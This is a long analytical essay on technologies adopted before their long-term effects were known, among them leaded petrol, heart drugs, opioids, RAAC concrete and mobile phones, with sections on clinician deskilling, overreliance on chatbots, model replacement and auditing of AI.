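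Formal oversight by doctors seems to be rare once a clinical AI tool goes live, although a widely shared claim holds that oversight disappears. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in which nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and none reported a formal system for involving them afterwards. Yesil does not name the review, and a paper that does not mention a system is weak evidence that the hospital had none. El Arab and colleagues found exceptions, including a service in which consultants gave images a second reading and investigated what the AI had missed.

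Continuous monitoring of hospital AI is feasible, at least for one tool in one organisation. The developers of a record-searching agent combined controlled experiments, clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking in a continuous system, and knew of no earlier example in the literature. They were assessing their own product, so their result shows that such monitoring can run but doesn't establish that it catches every fault. Hospitals differ greatly in staff and data systems, and a small one may not be able to copy the system.

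### Doctors who go back to working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the video, and randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with this help. In a paper published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happens when the same doctors work without it.

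Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, whether a doctor had its help depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
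|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to the program's marks look less carefully on their own.

Other changes could explain the fall. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and hurried doctors may miss more. The mix of patients may also have changed. Doctors using AI after its introduction had a lower detection rate than doctors working without it before, which would be expected if something had lowered detection in all colonoscopies. Lost skill could produce the same pattern if it lowered detection by more than the AI raised it, so the figures alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

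Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations, though it may be long enough to lose a habit of attention. To settle the question, researchers could introduce the program at different centres on randomly chosen dates and test every doctor without it at regular intervals. The result matters beyond colonoscopy because a hospital whose doctors have lost a skill cannot simply switch off software that proves faulty. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, recommends measuring loss of skill alongside accuracy in future studies.

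### Skills, reliance and wellbeing outside hospitals

In everyday use, there is often no correct answer to check a chatbot's response against. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish two problems in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer or handing over a task one should not, as when lawyers filed a court brief containing six cases that a chatbot had invented. *Overdependence* is the habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning, which can develop even if every answer is right.

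People often lose skills to machines with little harm. Calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, but hardly anyone minds because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues think language models are different because the models still make mistakes and people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement. Someone whose judgement weakens also becomes worse at noticing when the chatbot is wrong. This mechanism is plausible, but their paper argues for measuring the effect and does not measure it.

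Researchers classified 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025, using three language models as judges. Incidents of overreliance increased as AI spread and remained a substantial share of the total. The database contains only incidents that people chose to report and has no count of users, so it cannot show whether the risk per user is rising.

Experiments give firmer evidence over short periods. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey access to OpenAI's GPT-4 for some of their mathematics practice (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and did about as well in the exam as pupils who had never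 had AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar after-effect in randomised experiments with adults, whose ideas remained less varied after the researchers took the AI away.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, with different kinds of voice and conversation (Fang and colleagues, 2025). People who chose to spend more time with it reported feeling lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, and they socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more. They could measure use directly, so recall bias is less of a worry than in the early phone studies.

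None of these studies lasted long enough to test for harm that builds up over years, and ChatGPT only turned four in November 2026. The studies show that a person's work can get worse when AI is taken away after a few weeks of use, but they provide little evidence of what ten years of use would do to someone who began at school.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew a model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained at once. Some had fitted their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a companion and said the new model lacked its warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026 the company retired it from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people.

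The complaints about the removal of GPT-4o are only a crude measure of dependence, because they came from a vocal minority and a newer chatbot was available in its place. But they show the kind of opposition a firm would face if it had to withdraw a model for safety, since a model that caused slow harm might be just as popular. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o in a day, far faster than anyone could take lead out of petrol, but it could also restore the model just as fast when customers asked.

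Dependence on AI at work is easier to measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work, so the figure does not mean that Claude decides what the company builds. But to match this output without AI, the engineers would have to write more than ten times as much code by hand. AI companies are an extreme case because they build the tools and have strong reasons to use them.

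### Studies of models that no longer exist

Lead and flecainide stayed the same while researchers studied them, but AI companies replace their models within months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published in June 2025, lists eight leading models as of that March, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. It also discusses the newer Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

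Researchers cannot study AI systems as quickly as companies replace them. The Michigan team tested Epic's alarm on patients from 2018 and 2019 and published in 2021, and Epic replaced the alarm the following year. The volunteers in the four-week wellbeing trial talked to GPT-4o, which OpenAI first withdrew less than five months after the results appeared. Defenders of any new model can argue, perhaps correctly, that the evidence against the old one no longer applies.

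Replacing models can also completely hide a harm that develops slowly. If a harm takes two years of steady use to appear and each model lasts nine months, nobody will use a single model long enough to be hurt by it. A study of any one version would find no harm, even if people who had moved from version to version were being hurt.

Whether findings about older models still apply depends on the cause of the harm. A better model may invent fewer court cases, but doctors who rely on AI may stop looking carefully whichever model they use, and a more accurate one could make this worse by giving them less reason to check. Long studies therefore make more sense if they follow people, as COSMOS did with phone users, and record which models each person used and how much. Companies already have that information, as phone companies had call records.

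Fast replacement also protects people. Owners can keep a faulty roof or an old web server for decades, but a company that runs its AI model on its own computers can fix a fault for every user at once. An update can also introduce a new fault just as widely. As with any standardised design, a single flaw in a model shared by a billion people can affect them all. Ibrahim and colleagues make this point about hospitals and other public services that buy the same AI system.

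### Comparisons with asbestos, tobacco and the internet

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has compared AI to asbestos because it is extremely useful, is hidden in everything and would be hard to remove if it turned out to be harmful. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* extends the comparison to PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and human blood. Toxicologists at DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed its evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

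The essay's strongest point is that some harm can't be seen in any single case. Applicants may at least notice when hiring software rejects them outright, but if it ranks them a little lower every time they apply, they lose chances for years without seeing why. As with small doses of lead, only a comparison across many people would show the damage. Regulators of chemicals have also had to guess what very low doses do. Some assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small, and others that there is a safe threshold, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude as a result. Nobody has the data to estimate how risk changes with hours spent with a chatbot.

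The essay concedes that the comparison between AI and industrial chemicals is imperfect. A chemical's properties are stable, while small changes to an AI model can alter its safety. Limits on a machine that produces text also raise questions of free expression that limits on chemicals do not. Unlike some chemicals, AI models do not remain in soil or blood after people stop using them.

Comparisons with asbestos, PFAS and tobacco are also selective, because these examples are famous for having proved harmful. People could have used the same examples to support warnings about brain tumours from mobile phones, but studies since then have been largely reassuring. The examples can show how harm might go unnoticed, but not how likely harm is.

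The California report, which Bommasani and other scholars wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, uses past cases more cautiously. It takes a lesson about timing from the internet, which was built for a small community whose members trusted one another. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974 and called for better security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it disabled 5 to 10% of them in a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove. From tobacco and oil, the report concludes that governments need independent checks on what companies say about their own products.

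They note that AI companies may not have the motives or follow the path of tobacco and oil firms, and that many have published safety plans. They also include cases where rules worked well alongside new products, such as seat belts and building codes. Their recommendations include legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release, similar to the post-market monitoring of drugs.

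In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) studied the Challenger space shuttle explosion, Chernobyl and other disasters, and found that people inside the organisations had known of the hazards but the institutions had failed to act. They see the same pattern in AI, and disagree that the danger lies in what nobody could foresee. One widely used program chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs, although its developers had been concerned about bias.

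Kroll and colleagues study past disasters, and someone had nearly always warned of them. But many warnings are not followed by disaster, and people at the time have to decide which to believe. Their argument is most convincing when a check is easy and nobody makes it, as when a hospital switches on a sepsis alarm without first testing it on the hospital's own records.

### Whether society has time to adapt

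Narayanan and Kapoor, who explained the fault in the sepsis alarm, think AI's effects will take decades to unfold. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the products companies build with it, and the changes people make to use those products. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers.

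In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most costly. When they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk of crime or child abuse, most relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas. Driverless cars took more than 20 years to develop because each round of learning had to be safe. They also think headline figures exaggerate uptake. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If they are right, society will have time to notice problems and write rules, as stock exchanges did after the sudden crash of 2010.

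Their figure for working hours is more than two years old, and the number of ChatGPT users has grown severalfold since then. But their distinction between trying a tool and changing one's work around it still matters, and researchers should measure how many people have done the second. Someone who uses a chatbot for one email a week is not dependent on it, so the number of users does not show how many people are dependent.

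They use the sepsis alarm as an example of why safety-critical work adopts AI slowly, but it is harder for them to explain. They attribute its failure to complex models with too many inputs. Yet the first version was a form of regression, one of the old and simple techniques they describe, and hundreds of hospitals still installed it before the Michigan test. Adding an alarm to a records system that a hospital already uses requires no new buildings and little training. Caution about complicated methods therefore gives less protection than they suggest when a familiar supplier adds a tool to a familiar product.

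Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to hold back high-risk uses, and they cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices. The FDA reviewed the 1,357 devices but cleared most of them without requiring evidence that patients fared better. Hospitals would have the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expect only if outsiders tested a tool before it spread. The second sepsis alarm was already in hundreds of hospitals when researchers published the four-system test in 2026.

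## What the cases share and where they differ

All eight technologies came into use before anyone had evidence covering the length of time people would go on using them. Firm evidence took from about two years to more than fifty to arrive.

| Technology | Evidence at launch | Wide use to firm evidence | Dependence | How people found out | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Almost none in 1923; a study of 252 men before sales resumed in 1926 | About 50 years | Technical | Comparison of children with high and low lead | Modest for road fuel, but the lead stays in the soil |
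| Heart-rhythm drugs | Fewer extra heartbeats | About 2 years | Little | Randomised trial | A visit to the doctor |
| Opioids for chronic pain | Short trials and small groups of patients | Over 20 years | Bodily | Rising overdose deaths, then a year-long trial | Withdrawal, pain, possibly more suicides |
| Lightweight concrete (RAAC) | No record of decades in British roofs | About 30 years to widespread failures, 60 to sudden collapses | Institutional, hidden | Roofs failed | £211 million for schools by October 2025, with most rebuilding to come |
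| French reactors | No operating record for the new size when bulk orders began | About 25 to 35 years | Institutional | Inspection for a different fault | Most of a €10 billion fall in the 2022 electricity trade balance |
| Open-source code | Review by volunteers | 2 years (Heartbleed), 8 (Log4Shell) | Hidden | Outside researchers | Emergency repairs; 33,000 hours in one US department |
| Mobile phones | Limits on heating, no long-term studies | About 25 years, mostly reassuring | Networks and habits | Cohort studies and cancer registers | Nobody had to stop |
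| AI | Mostly developers' own tests | Not yet available | Skills and working habits | Outside tests of some tools | Unknown |

How long a harm went unnoticed depended less on how slowly it developed than on whether anybody compared users with non-users. Flecainide and encainide had been on sale for only two or three years when the US government's randomised trial showed they were dangerous. Lead lowers a child's IQ within a few years, yet half a century passed before Herbert Needleman compared children who had more lead in their teeth with children who had less. The Heartbleed bug also went unnoticed for a time, though it could have done damage from the day OpenSSL released the faulty code.

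How hard a technology was to stop using bore little relation to the harm it did. The two heart drugs probably killed thousands of Americans a year at their peak, yet most patients could stop taking them after seeing a doctor. RAAC is not known to have hurt any pupil or teacher in a school, but replacing it will cost billions of pounds.

Outsiders made most of the discoveries. The main exception is EDF, whose own inspectors found the cracks at Civaux, though the inspection was compulsory.

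### Warnings that nobody followed up

In several cases someone had documented the danger. William Mansfield Clark warned of lead dust in the streets in 1922, and the committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 asked for further study that the government did not fund. The deaths in John Hampton's lorcainide trial went unpublished for 13 years. Britain's main construction laboratory described sagging and rusting RAAC planks in 1996, and schools in England were still checking for the material in 2023.

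In fewer cases, people really did not know the risk. Engineers had reasonable grounds to trust the steel in France's reactor pipes, and regulators in the 1990s had no way to learn quickly whether decades of phone use would cause brain tumours.

Opioids fall in between. Doctors had long known that tolerance and addiction were possible, but nobody ran a year-long randomised comparison with other painkillers for back and joint pain until the SPACE trial began recruiting in 2013. The trial needed only 240 patients, so the evidence could have been collected earlier.

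Old warnings look stronger in hindsight than they were, because people forget the ones that came to nothing. It is fairer to ask how much money and time a check would have taken. Inspecting schools for RAAC and monitoring the users of leaded petrol were both cheap, whereas establishing whether phones were safe in the long term before launch would have delayed them by decades.

### Kinds of dependence

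Opioids create bodily dependence, so the patient bears the cost of stopping, and withdrawal can pass for proof that the drug works.

Technical dependence arises when equipment has to fit together, as engines had to fit leaded fuel. It fades as people replace the equipment, which takes a few years for phones and a decade or two for cars, but may take 60 years for a reactor.

Institutional dependence means that an organisation cannot do its job without the technology. A hospital cannot close its operating theatres just because the roof may be unsafe, and France could not switch off many more reactors in winter without risking power cuts. The remedy is spare capacity, but it looks wasteful in most years.

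Hidden dependence is the easiest kind to prevent, since that takes only a list of what is installed where. It can make a quick repair slow, as it did with Log4j and the roofs of British schools.

AI could create several kinds of dependence at once. Hospitals may build routines around it, doctors may lose the skills to work without it, and suppliers may put the same model into different products without the buyers knowing.

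### Which technologies people remember

Seven of the eight cases are well known because something went wrong or because people fear it will, so they cannot show how often early adoption ends badly. Suppose people adopt 1,000 technologies before anyone knows the long-term effects, and 20 prove harmful. If historians write about half of the harmful ones and one in a hundred of the harmless ones, there will be about ten histories of each. A reader of those histories would put the risk at about 50%, although only 2% of the technologies were harmful.

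The same problem affects two large collections of such histories from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. One of them, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Its editors asked a specialist on each hazard to date the early warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs. The delays were long. The first clear warning about asbestos dates from 1898, but many thousands of Europeans were still expected to die of cancer caused by asbestos in the 50 years after 2001. According to the preface, a lack of political will was more to blame than a lack of trustworthy information.

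The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more cases, including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, mobile phones and nanotechnology. Its contributors worked from seven common questions, and other specialists reviewed the chapters. It also reprints the twelve lessons the editors drew from the earlier volume, including paying for long-term monitoring, testing under real conditions, comparing a technology with its alternatives, keeping regulators independent of interested parties, and acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" before the science is complete.

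The lessons on monitoring and independence fit the record well, especially for leaded petrol. The lesson about acting on reasonable concern is harder to judge from these volumes, because the concern proved right in nearly every case they cover.

The choice of authors adds to the difficulty. The agency picked people who were heavily involved in their subjects, and they brought prior commitments as well as expertise. For example, Lennart Hardell co-wrote the chapter on phones and brain tumours, and national cancer rates have not borne out the high risks his studies reported. The chapter on leaded petrol describes alcohol as an equally effective alternative in 1925. Alcohol was as good at stopping engine knock, but it was not clearly as plentiful or as cheap.

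### Counting false alarms

The agency knew that it had collected only cases in which a danger was missed. While preparing the 2001 volume, its editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precaution proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in their chapter of the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature, interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and listed 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. Most came from four books by critics of health scares or of regulation.

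They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists had since reached "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Their cases fall into the following groups.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but regulators took no action | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
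| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long American reluctance to approve irradiated food, extra maize planted in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return in force, and the swine flu programme of 1976. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few and that fear of them should not stop regulators from taking justified precautions.

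The swine flu programme complicates that conclusion. In January 1976 a new influenza strain, similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The expected epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because reports had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. About one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

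By the rule of three, a trial would have needed at least 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of showing at least one case of a harm that rare. As a precaution, officials had given a new product to 40 million people in a few months. A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making and storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. Other officials thought that distribution would take too long once an epidemic began, which was a serious objection.

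When the count first appeared in a journal, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm. For example, they treated an assumption that children were exposed to contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, was real. Their entry on homocysteine, a substance in the blood, supports his complaint. They class it as a real cause of clogged arteries, but large trials have found that lowering it with vitamins does not prevent heart attacks. Cardiologists made the same mistake when they assumed that extra heartbeats caused death.

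*The perils of precaution*, a critique by the Scientific Alliance, a campaigning group, calls the 2013 volume political and its confidence threshold subjective. The second point is fair, and Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. But the critique is wrong to say that they left open the question of a link between the vaccine and autism. They reported that large studies had found none, and put the case among alarms on which regulators had not acted.

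The count of four false alarms depends heavily on the 32 uncertain cases. The researchers classified another 32 cases as either real risks or false alarms, and one in eight of these was a false alarm. If every uncertain case turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on all of them, the total would be 36 false alarms in 88 cases, or 41%. The true share lies between these two figures if the researchers sorted the other cases correctly, which Cox disputes.

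Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better sample, described in Resources for the Future's review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public alarms from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher listed in 1977, when the outcomes of many were still unknown. Mazur judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. With so few cases, the true share of valid alarms could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Heavy news coverage made no difference to whether an alarm proved valid.

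By Mazur's test, Clark's letter on lead, Hampton's trial and early research on phones deserved attention because they came from working scientists. But all 31 of Mazur's cases had caused a public controversy. Neither his list nor Hansen and Tickner's includes technologies that never alarmed anyone, or useful products that companies kept off the market because of the rules.

### What waiting costs

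Records don't identify the patients who die because regulators have not yet approved a drug that could have saved them. Critics of the 1962 American drug law tried to count such losses, and they called the delay in American approvals relative to other countries the *drug lag*.

The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall would have happened anyway, he built a model in which companies develop more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors are growing, and fewer when many drugs are already on the market. Fitted to the years before the 1962 drug law, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. Peltzman therefore attributed the whole fall to the law, and calculated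 that it caused patients a loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drugs.

The model uses only 15 years of data to forecast the next eight, though a comparison with Britain gives it some support. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced only 0.52 times as many. However, Peltzman's article weighs the loss of useful drugs against the money saved on useless ones and leaves out any deaths or injuries that the law prevented.

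William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, found in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) that nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. He reported in *Rx* (1979) that the United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania, the 51st to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve co-trimoxazole, a common antibiotic. He estimated that practolol, a beta blocker, could save at least 10,000 American heart patients a year, although its toxic effects had led the maker to withdraw it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s.

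Defenders of the FDA replied that the United States had avoided harm by avoiding new drugs. British patients suffered more toxic effects, as one would expect with more new drugs on sale, and practolol had damaged some patients' eyes. Wardell thought this harm was small compared with the lives practolol could save.

The record on heart drugs supports both sides. Wardell was right about beta blockers. Two years after his article, a Norwegian trial showed that one of them reduced deaths after a heart attack. But he also listed slow approval of drugs against irregular heartbeats as a harm of regulation, and the FDA later approved two such drugs, which proved deadly in the CAST trial. His evidence for beta blockers was stronger, because a 1975 trial with about 3,000 patients had reported fewer deaths on one of them, practolol, whereas the case for the rhythm drugs rested mainly on heart recordings.

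A 2024 article in Regulation, a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide when the birth defects came to light, and would probably have approved it eventually, even under the 1962 law. That may be so, since Frances Kelsey's delay protected Americans mainly by giving doctors elsewhere time to discover the harm, but not every country can wait for others to use a drug first.

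The lag also shrank without a return to the old rules. According to *The drug lag* (1989), 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States from 1977 to 1987. Of the drugs available in both countries, 114 still reached Britain first and 41 reached the United States first. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Approvals became faster, and companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. Some of the delay had therefore come from slow paperwork that did not protect patients.

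Doctors can also be slow to use a treatment that regulators are not holding back. Streptokinase dissolves the blood clot that causes a heart attack. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992) added the trials of the drug one at a time, in the order they had appeared, and recalculated the combined result after each. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined result already showed a significant reduction in deaths. Another 25 trials with more than 34,000 patients hardly changed the estimate.

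A companion analysis in the same year compared such results with 30 years of textbook chapters and review articles. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, experts had overlooked both effective and dangerous treatments. Most did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs until the late 1980s, after two very large trials. In one of them, streptokinase cut deaths by 19%. If 12 in 100 patients would otherwise die, the drug would save about 23 lives per 1,000 treated. With 100,000 eligible patients a year, a decade's delay would lead to about 23,000 avoidable deaths, comparable with the toll of a widely used harmful drug.

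Combining small trials can also mislead. *Misleading meta-analysis* (1995) describes the case of magnesium, another treatment for heart attacks. By 1990 seven trials together showed a substantial fall in deaths, and in 1993 some researchers urged doctors to adopt it at once. A trial with about 58,000 patients then found no benefit. Small trials with disappointing results, like Hampton's, are less likely to be published, so the published ones can make a treatment look better than it is. Testing the data repeatedly as they accumulate can also mislead. If a treatment does nothing, ten tests at the usual 5% level give about a 19% chance of at least one false "significant" result.

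The streptokinase case is strong evidence that delay can kill, but it is weak evidence against demanding proof, because the proof already existed and few people had combined the trial results. Faster adoption would have required better use of that evidence, without lowering the standard of proof.

### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle*, which is part of the EU's founding treaties, holds that authorities may act against a suspected hazard before scientists have established it. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in the early 2000s that the principle gives no guidance in its strong form, which treats any possible harm as reason enough to forbid a course of action. Banning a technology and allowing it both carry risks, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein wrote that people think it gives an answer because they notice some risks and overlook others, such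 as the illnesses that a banned drug would have cured.

Swine flu illustrates the objection. Officials who feared an epidemic and officials who feared a new vaccine could both have appealed to the precautionary principle, which would have given no basis for deciding between them.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that few people hold the strong version. They say the principle changes how much evidence regulators should require before acting, and that regulators can apply it to the risks of the remedy too. Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, distinguish several interpretations and argue that precaution need not conflict with science or hold back innovation. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to companies that would bear the short-term costs, and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence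 before accepting that something is harmful. Sunstein's objection is logical, so pointing to opponents' motives does not answer it.

American officials handled nitrites in cured meat better. Nitrites prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can also form cancer-causing compounds. Officials weighed both risks and decided against a ban. In 1978 they required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that the nitrite remaining in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

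A simple calculation separates the reasonable version from the strong one. Let q be the chance that a technology is harmful, H the damage if people adopt it widely before finding out, and B the benefit they lose by waiting if it is safe. Assuming that waiting reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when

q × H > (1 − q) × B

or, rearranged, when q is greater than B/(B + H). If the possible damage equals the benefit lost, waiting pays only when harm is more likely than not. If the damage is nine times as large, a 10% chance of harm is enough.

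Dependence raises H because people go on suffering the damage while they struggle to stop using the technology. This is a reason to be more cautious with a building material or a fuel additive than with a product people can replace next year. For phones, a full test would have taken about 25 years, which made B very large. Under the formula, monitoring, where it is available, is also a better choice than simply banning or permitting a technology, because it reduces H and keeps most of B.

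### Tools that narrow the gap

Four tools could have done some of this work, each in different cases.

| Tool | Would have helped most | Would have helped least |
|---|---|---|
| Approval that depends on later studies | Opioids, heart-rhythm drugs | Reactor pipes, whose cracks took decades to appear |
| Registries and inventories | RAAC, open-source code | Leaded petrol, once nearly everyone was exposed |
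| Staged release | Leaded petrol, hospital AI | Mobile phones |
| Alternatives in working order | French reactors, RAAC hospitals | Heart-rhythm drugs, which were already easy to replace |

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness on a surrogate endpoint, provided that the maker then confirms the benefit to patients. But a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those were past their planned completion dates. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. Results from its confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, showed no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

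The opioid case has the same weakness. The trial of long-term pain relief that the FDA ordered was still unfinished in 2025, nearly 30 years after the agency approved OxyContin. If the FDA had made such a trial a condition of approval in 1995, with a fixed end date, researchers could have studied people starting treatment. Before flecainide and encainide went on sale, the FDA could have required their makers to start a trial that counted deaths. Congress spelled out this power for conditional approvals in late 2022.

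Australia and Britain keep registries of artificial joints, in which surgeons report each operation and any later replacement. Some hip implants of the 2000s had a metal ball in a metal socket, and the surfaces shed particles as they rubbed together, which damaged the surrounding tissue. From 2007 the Australian registry reported that surgeons were replacing one of these implants, DePuy's ASR, unusually often. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales showed that 12 to 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, several times the rate for ordinary hip implants. About 93,000 people had received the ASR.

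The registries worked because they recorded the exact product and included many others for comparison, but they were a slow way to find a fault that large. If 13% of one implant and 3% of another fail within five years, a randomised trial needs only about 110 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Registries are most useful for harms that are too rare or appear too late for a trial to detect.

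A register of British buildings containing RAAC would have spared the government years of asking owners what their roofs were made of, though it would not have predicted the collapses. Software ingredient lists could save similar searching after the next flaw like the one in Log4j, if companies fill them in completely. A register would not have helped with leaded petrol by the 1930s, because there were few unexposed people left for comparison.

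Staged release can limit how many people a product harms before its delayed effects are known. Suppose a product starts with 3,000 users and the number doubles every year, reaching 96,000 after five years. If 1% of users fall ill exactly five years after starting, 960 people are already bound to fall ill when the first cases appear. If the maker keeps the number at 3,000 for those five years, 30 people will fall ill. But the other 93,000 have to wait, including those the product would have helped.

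Leaded petrol was a good candidate for staged adoption. The government could have allowed sales in some cities but not others while public researchers tested children in both. The researchers might still have failed to measure exposure well enough, but they could have continued the comparison for as long as they needed. Hospital AI is easier to stage, since a hospital can run a sepsis alarm silently on its own patients before staff start using it, and a supplier can begin with a few hospitals. Staging helps much less when harms take decades to appear. EDF would have had to pause its programme for a generation to see the cracks before continuing.

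*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related tool for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Independent auditors would examine non-public information about a company's models and safety practices, and their findings would lapse automatically once the system had changed too much. This suits AI because companies replace their models within months. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and be paid in new ways, so that they depend less on the companies they judge. The lead industry's payments to Robert Kehoe are a reason to take this seriously. Audits can check whether a company keeps its promises and can look for harms such as compulsive use, but learning how ten years of chatbot use affects people will still require researchers to follow users for ten years.

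A working alternative makes it easier to stop using a technology and reduces the harm done if the alarm proves false. Hansen and Tickner note that the long American delay over irradiated food did limited damage because producers could make food safer through better hygiene. France needed spare power stations, hospitals with RAAC roofs needed other space for their operating theatres, and patients on opioids needed pain clinics and insurance that covered other treatments. For AI, the equivalent is a doctor who still examines some patients without it.

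An alternative can have hidden faults too. Refiners in several countries used MTBE, which also prevents engine knock, as a partial replacement for lead. It dissolves easily in water, and it contaminated wells when storage tanks leaked.
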